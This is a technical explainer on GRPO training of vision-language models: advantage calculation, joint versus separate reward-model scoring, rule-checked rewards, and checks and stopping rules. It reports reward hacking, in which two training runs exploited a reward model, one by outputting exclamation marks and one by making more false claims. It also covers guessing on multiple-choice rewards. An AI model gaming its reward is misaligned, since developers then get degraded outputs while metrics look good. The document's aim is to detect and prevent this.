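Suppose a reward model gives scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 to the four answers to the kitchen shelf question. A is correct, B has one error, C has two and D is the worst. GRPO converts these scores into advantages:

1. The average score is 0.7.
2. The differences from the average are 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4.
3. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is about 0.367.
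4. Dividing each difference by 0.367 gives advantages of about 1.36, 0.54, −0.82 and −1.09.

The size of an advantage determines how strongly training encourages an answer, or discourages it if the advantage is negative. *VisPlay* (2025), a method for training vision-language models, adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation in its advantage formula to prevent division by zero when all the scores are the same.

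Adding 10 to every score raises the average to 10.7 but doesn't change how far each score is from the average, so the advantages stay the same. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) explains that subtracting the group average removes any offset shared by all answers to a question and keeps the answers in the same order. GRPO therefore doesn't need scores with a fixed zero point.

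The table shows how errors in order and spacing change the advantages.

| Case | Scores for A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.36 | 0.54 | −0.82 | −1.09 |
| A and B swapped | 0.9, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.36 | −0.82 | −1.09 |
| B and C swapped | 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.36 | −0.82 | 0.54 | −1.09 |
| Same order, larger gap after A | 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.67 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.96 |
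| Same order, tiny gaps | 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

Swapping A and B makes best-of-N selection return the wrong answer. GRPO still encourages A, but encourages B more than twice as strongly. Swapping B and C doesn't affect selection, but GRPO then encourages C, which has two errors, and discourages B, which has only one.

Training also depends on the gaps between scores, not just their order. With the original scores, the wrong answer B is above average, so training makes it more likely. A larger gap between A and B gives B a negative advantage. In the last row, the four scores are almost equal, but the advantages are about as large as in the first row because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps. If those gaps are only noise, the training signal is noise too.

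Cancelling offsets also means that if all four answers share a flaw that lowers each score by the same amount, the advantages don't change, so GRPO doesn't train the model to correct the flaw.

### The GRPO experiment with joint and separate scoring

Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts containing images or video. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the joint-scoring model scored them together. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with a separate-scoring reward model in four configurations and reported the most stable one as the main result.

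| Benchmark | Before training | Joint scoring | Separate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate (%) | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench, score | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal, score from 0 to 6 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

Joint scoring did better on all three benchmarks, though separate scoring achieved most of the gain on MMHal, which tests for false claims about images. A GPT-4 model judged the answers on all three, so some of the improvement could reflect a style that such judges prefer. The reward data included 7,198 human preferences from the WildVision project, which may have helped on the WildVision benchmark in particular.

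Two of the four separate-scoring runs exploited the reward. This means that training found answers that the reward model scores highly even though they are bad. One model ended up repeating exclamation marks in response to every input, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of simple questions about images, fell from 86.7% to about zero. The other made many more false claims. The settings differed between the runs:

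| Scoring | Part of the language model trained | Learning rate | Penalty weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All weights | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Exclamation marks |
| Separate | All weights | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate up from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Separate | All weights | 0.000001 | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5%, WildVision 53.4% |

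The rank sets the size of the matrices that LoRA adds. The penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, so a higher weight should make exploitation harder. The joint-scoring run had the highest learning rate, which should make exploitation more likely, but its penalty was 2.5 times as strong as in the two runs that failed. No separate-scoring run used the same settings, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the type of scoring.

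There are also too few runs to show that joint scoring prevents exploitation. Even if joint scoring failed half the time, as separate scoring did, a single run would have a 50% chance of succeeding.

Yang and colleagues think joint scoring gave the better result because its scores are comparative. But GRPO subtracts the group average from each score, which makes separate scores comparative too. Joint scoring may still measure the differences between similar answers more reliably. The separate-scoring model may also simply have been worse, since separate scoring was much less accurate in the earlier comparison on this backbone. A fairer test would use two reward models with similar accuracy, identical GRPO settings and at least three seeds each.

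The researchers also cite the reward on validation prompts, which rose steadily with joint scoring and stayed flat with separate scoring. This is weak evidence of better answers, because a model can also raise its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Joint scores also have no fixed zero, so their average can shift without any change in answer quality.

### Little change on multi-image questions

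The experiment included two multi-image benchmarks, MuirBench and MMIU. On MMIU, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 55.9% with joint scoring and stayed at 55.5% with separate scoring. *PeRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with several images, lists 11,698 questions for MMIU. With that many questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.46 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. On MuirBench, where Molmo2-4B started at 60.5%, Yang and colleagues describe performance as preserved rather than improved.

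The model's open-ended answers therefore improved without a clear improvement in its multi-image reasoning. Both benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, so they would not measure an improvement in how fully or clearly the model explains several photographs. The training prompts were also not designed to require several images. MIA-DPO, which used preference pairs that did involve several images, raised multi-image accuracy more clearly, although with different models and benchmarks.

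### Rewards checked against known answers

If a question has a known answer, a simple program can replace the reward model. The program extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *VisPlay* lists mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code as suitable tasks. In the kitchen shelf example, only A is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are 1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others, so training no longer encourages B.

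If all the answers to a question are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore look for questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. *PeRL* had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each candidate question ten times and filtered the questions by its accuracy, which lowered the average accuracy from 78% to 38%.

*PeRL* then trained that model on 22,000 multi-image questions and 36,000 single-image mathematics questions. For the multi-image questions, it also changed the order of the images and adjusted the correct answer where necessary. For example, "the second image" became "the third image" if that image moved to third place. The model wrote six answers for each of the two orders, and GRPO compared all twelve with one average.

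Accuracy on MMIU rose from 52.0% to 54.2%, and on BLINK from 55.2% to 58.5%. Most of the MMIU gain depended on changing the image order, since the same training without it reached only 52.3%. Training on the single-image questions alone lowered accuracy slightly, to 51.7% on MMIU and 53.2% on BLINK.

Checked rewards can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training data. In *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,509 questions that require precise visual comparison, rewarding correct answers and the required format. One version reasoned only in text, while another could also use ten image tools, such as cropping a photograph or laying one over another. On MosaicBench, their own test with the same kinds of task, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 53.0% without the tools and to 63.3% with them, but both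 versions fell by about four points on MMIU.

| Starting model | Reward | Training questions | MMIU before (%) | MMIU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Joint-scoring model | Open-ended | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Known answers | Multi-image and single-image | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Known answers | Single-image only | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Known answers | Precise visual comparison | 61.0 | 56.8 |
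| Qwen3-VL-8B with image tools | Known answers | Precise visual comparison | 61.0 | 57.2 |

The rows come from different models and studies, so the changes are more informative than the levels. The changes suggest that the choice of training questions matters at least as much as the type of reward. A narrow set of questions probably caused the losses in the last two rows. Zhang, Han and colleagues also kept only questions that the starting model got wrong without the tools but sometimes right with them, which favours the version with tools.

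A program can check more than the final answer. In *MIRG-RL* (2025), the model marks objects with boxes. One reward measures how well each box overlaps the correct one, and another checks whether the model named the right image. For the kitchen shelf question, these rewards would distinguish a model that finds the radio in Friday's photograph from one that finds it only in Wednesday's. *CGC* (2026) builds similar rewards by combining single-image questions whose object locations are known. *MiCo* (2025) takes its reward from relationships between the images, so it needs no written questions and answers.

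### What checked rewards miss

*SynthRL* (2025) argues that a reward of 1 or 0 helps prevent exploitation. A meaningless response, such as a row of exclamation marks, would earn nothing, but a model that guesses on a question with four options would still earn the full reward a quarter of the time. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer also does little to show whether the reasoning uses the visual evidence. Removing questions that a model can answer without the images, as in the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), reduces this problem, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses every image.

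The main limitation is that many useful questions have no single correct answer. If a user asks for a description of how a shelf changed during the week, several answers can be right but differ in completeness and clarity. *PeRL* used GPT-4o to rewrite open-ended questions whose answers a program could not easily check. If the new question is which object disappeared, the reward no longer depends on the quality of the description.

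A developer who needs both abilities can combine rule-based rewards with rewards from human preferences, as the training of MiMo-VL-7B does in a single process. With GRPO, the developer can score every answer to one question with a rule and every answer to another with the reward model. GRPO standardizes each question's scores separately, so the two scales don't need to match.

### Checks before training

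The developer should test the reward model on answers from the model it will train. For GRPO, a useful test set has about 200 multi-image prompts with four answers each, ranked by people. The reward model's scores should give the top two answers in each group a positive advantage and the bottom two a negative one. The test result is the share of answers with the correct sign, which would be 50% for random scores. If the reward model scores the four answers jointly, the developer should repeat the test with the answers in four rotated orders, because an advantage that changes sign with the order is unreliable.

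The test should also include deliberately bad answers:

- an empty answer and a row of exclamation marks;
- a good answer to a different question;
- a correct answer followed by several confident false claims;
- the same answer written twice.

If any of these flawed answers scores higher than an ordinary good answer, the model being trained is likely to learn the same flaw. The developer can add such answers to the reward model's training data as rejected candidates. A reward model that passes the test may still be exploited, because training can produce flaws that nobody thought to test.

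The developer can also use questions with known answers to check how often the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same group. If this rate is close to 50% on multi-image questions, the rule is the better reward for those questions, and the reward model is unlikely to be reliable on similar open-ended ones.

### When to stop training

The average reward during training shows only whether the model is getting better at earning reward. The developer should save the model every 50 steps or so and test each version with measures that do not depend on the reward model. The limits below are about two standard errors where a standard error applies. They assume fresh samples of answers for each test.

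| Measure | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 multi-image questions with known answers | More than 4.4 points below the starting model |
| Share of 200 sampled answers with a false claim | More than 10 points above the starting model |
| Preference of a different judge, checked by people | Flat or falling at three tests in a row while the reward rises |
| Repeated text or answers that ignore the question | A pattern that appears across unrelated prompts |

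The increase from 39.6% to 52.1% in the failed separate-scoring run would have crossed the second limit. Anyone reading a handful of answers would have noticed the exclamation marks, so someone should read a sample at every test. A sharp rise in average length is a reason to look more closely, but not to stop if the longer answers are also more accurate.

After stopping, the developer should return to the last good version and identify which answers earned the high rewards. A lower learning rate and a stronger penalty may prevent the worst outcomes without making the reward useful. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the strongest penalty left both the hallucination rate and the WildVision win rate slightly below those of the starting model. The developer can address the reward model's error by adding the answers that exploited it to its training data as rejected candidates, and should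 then repeat the checks before resuming.
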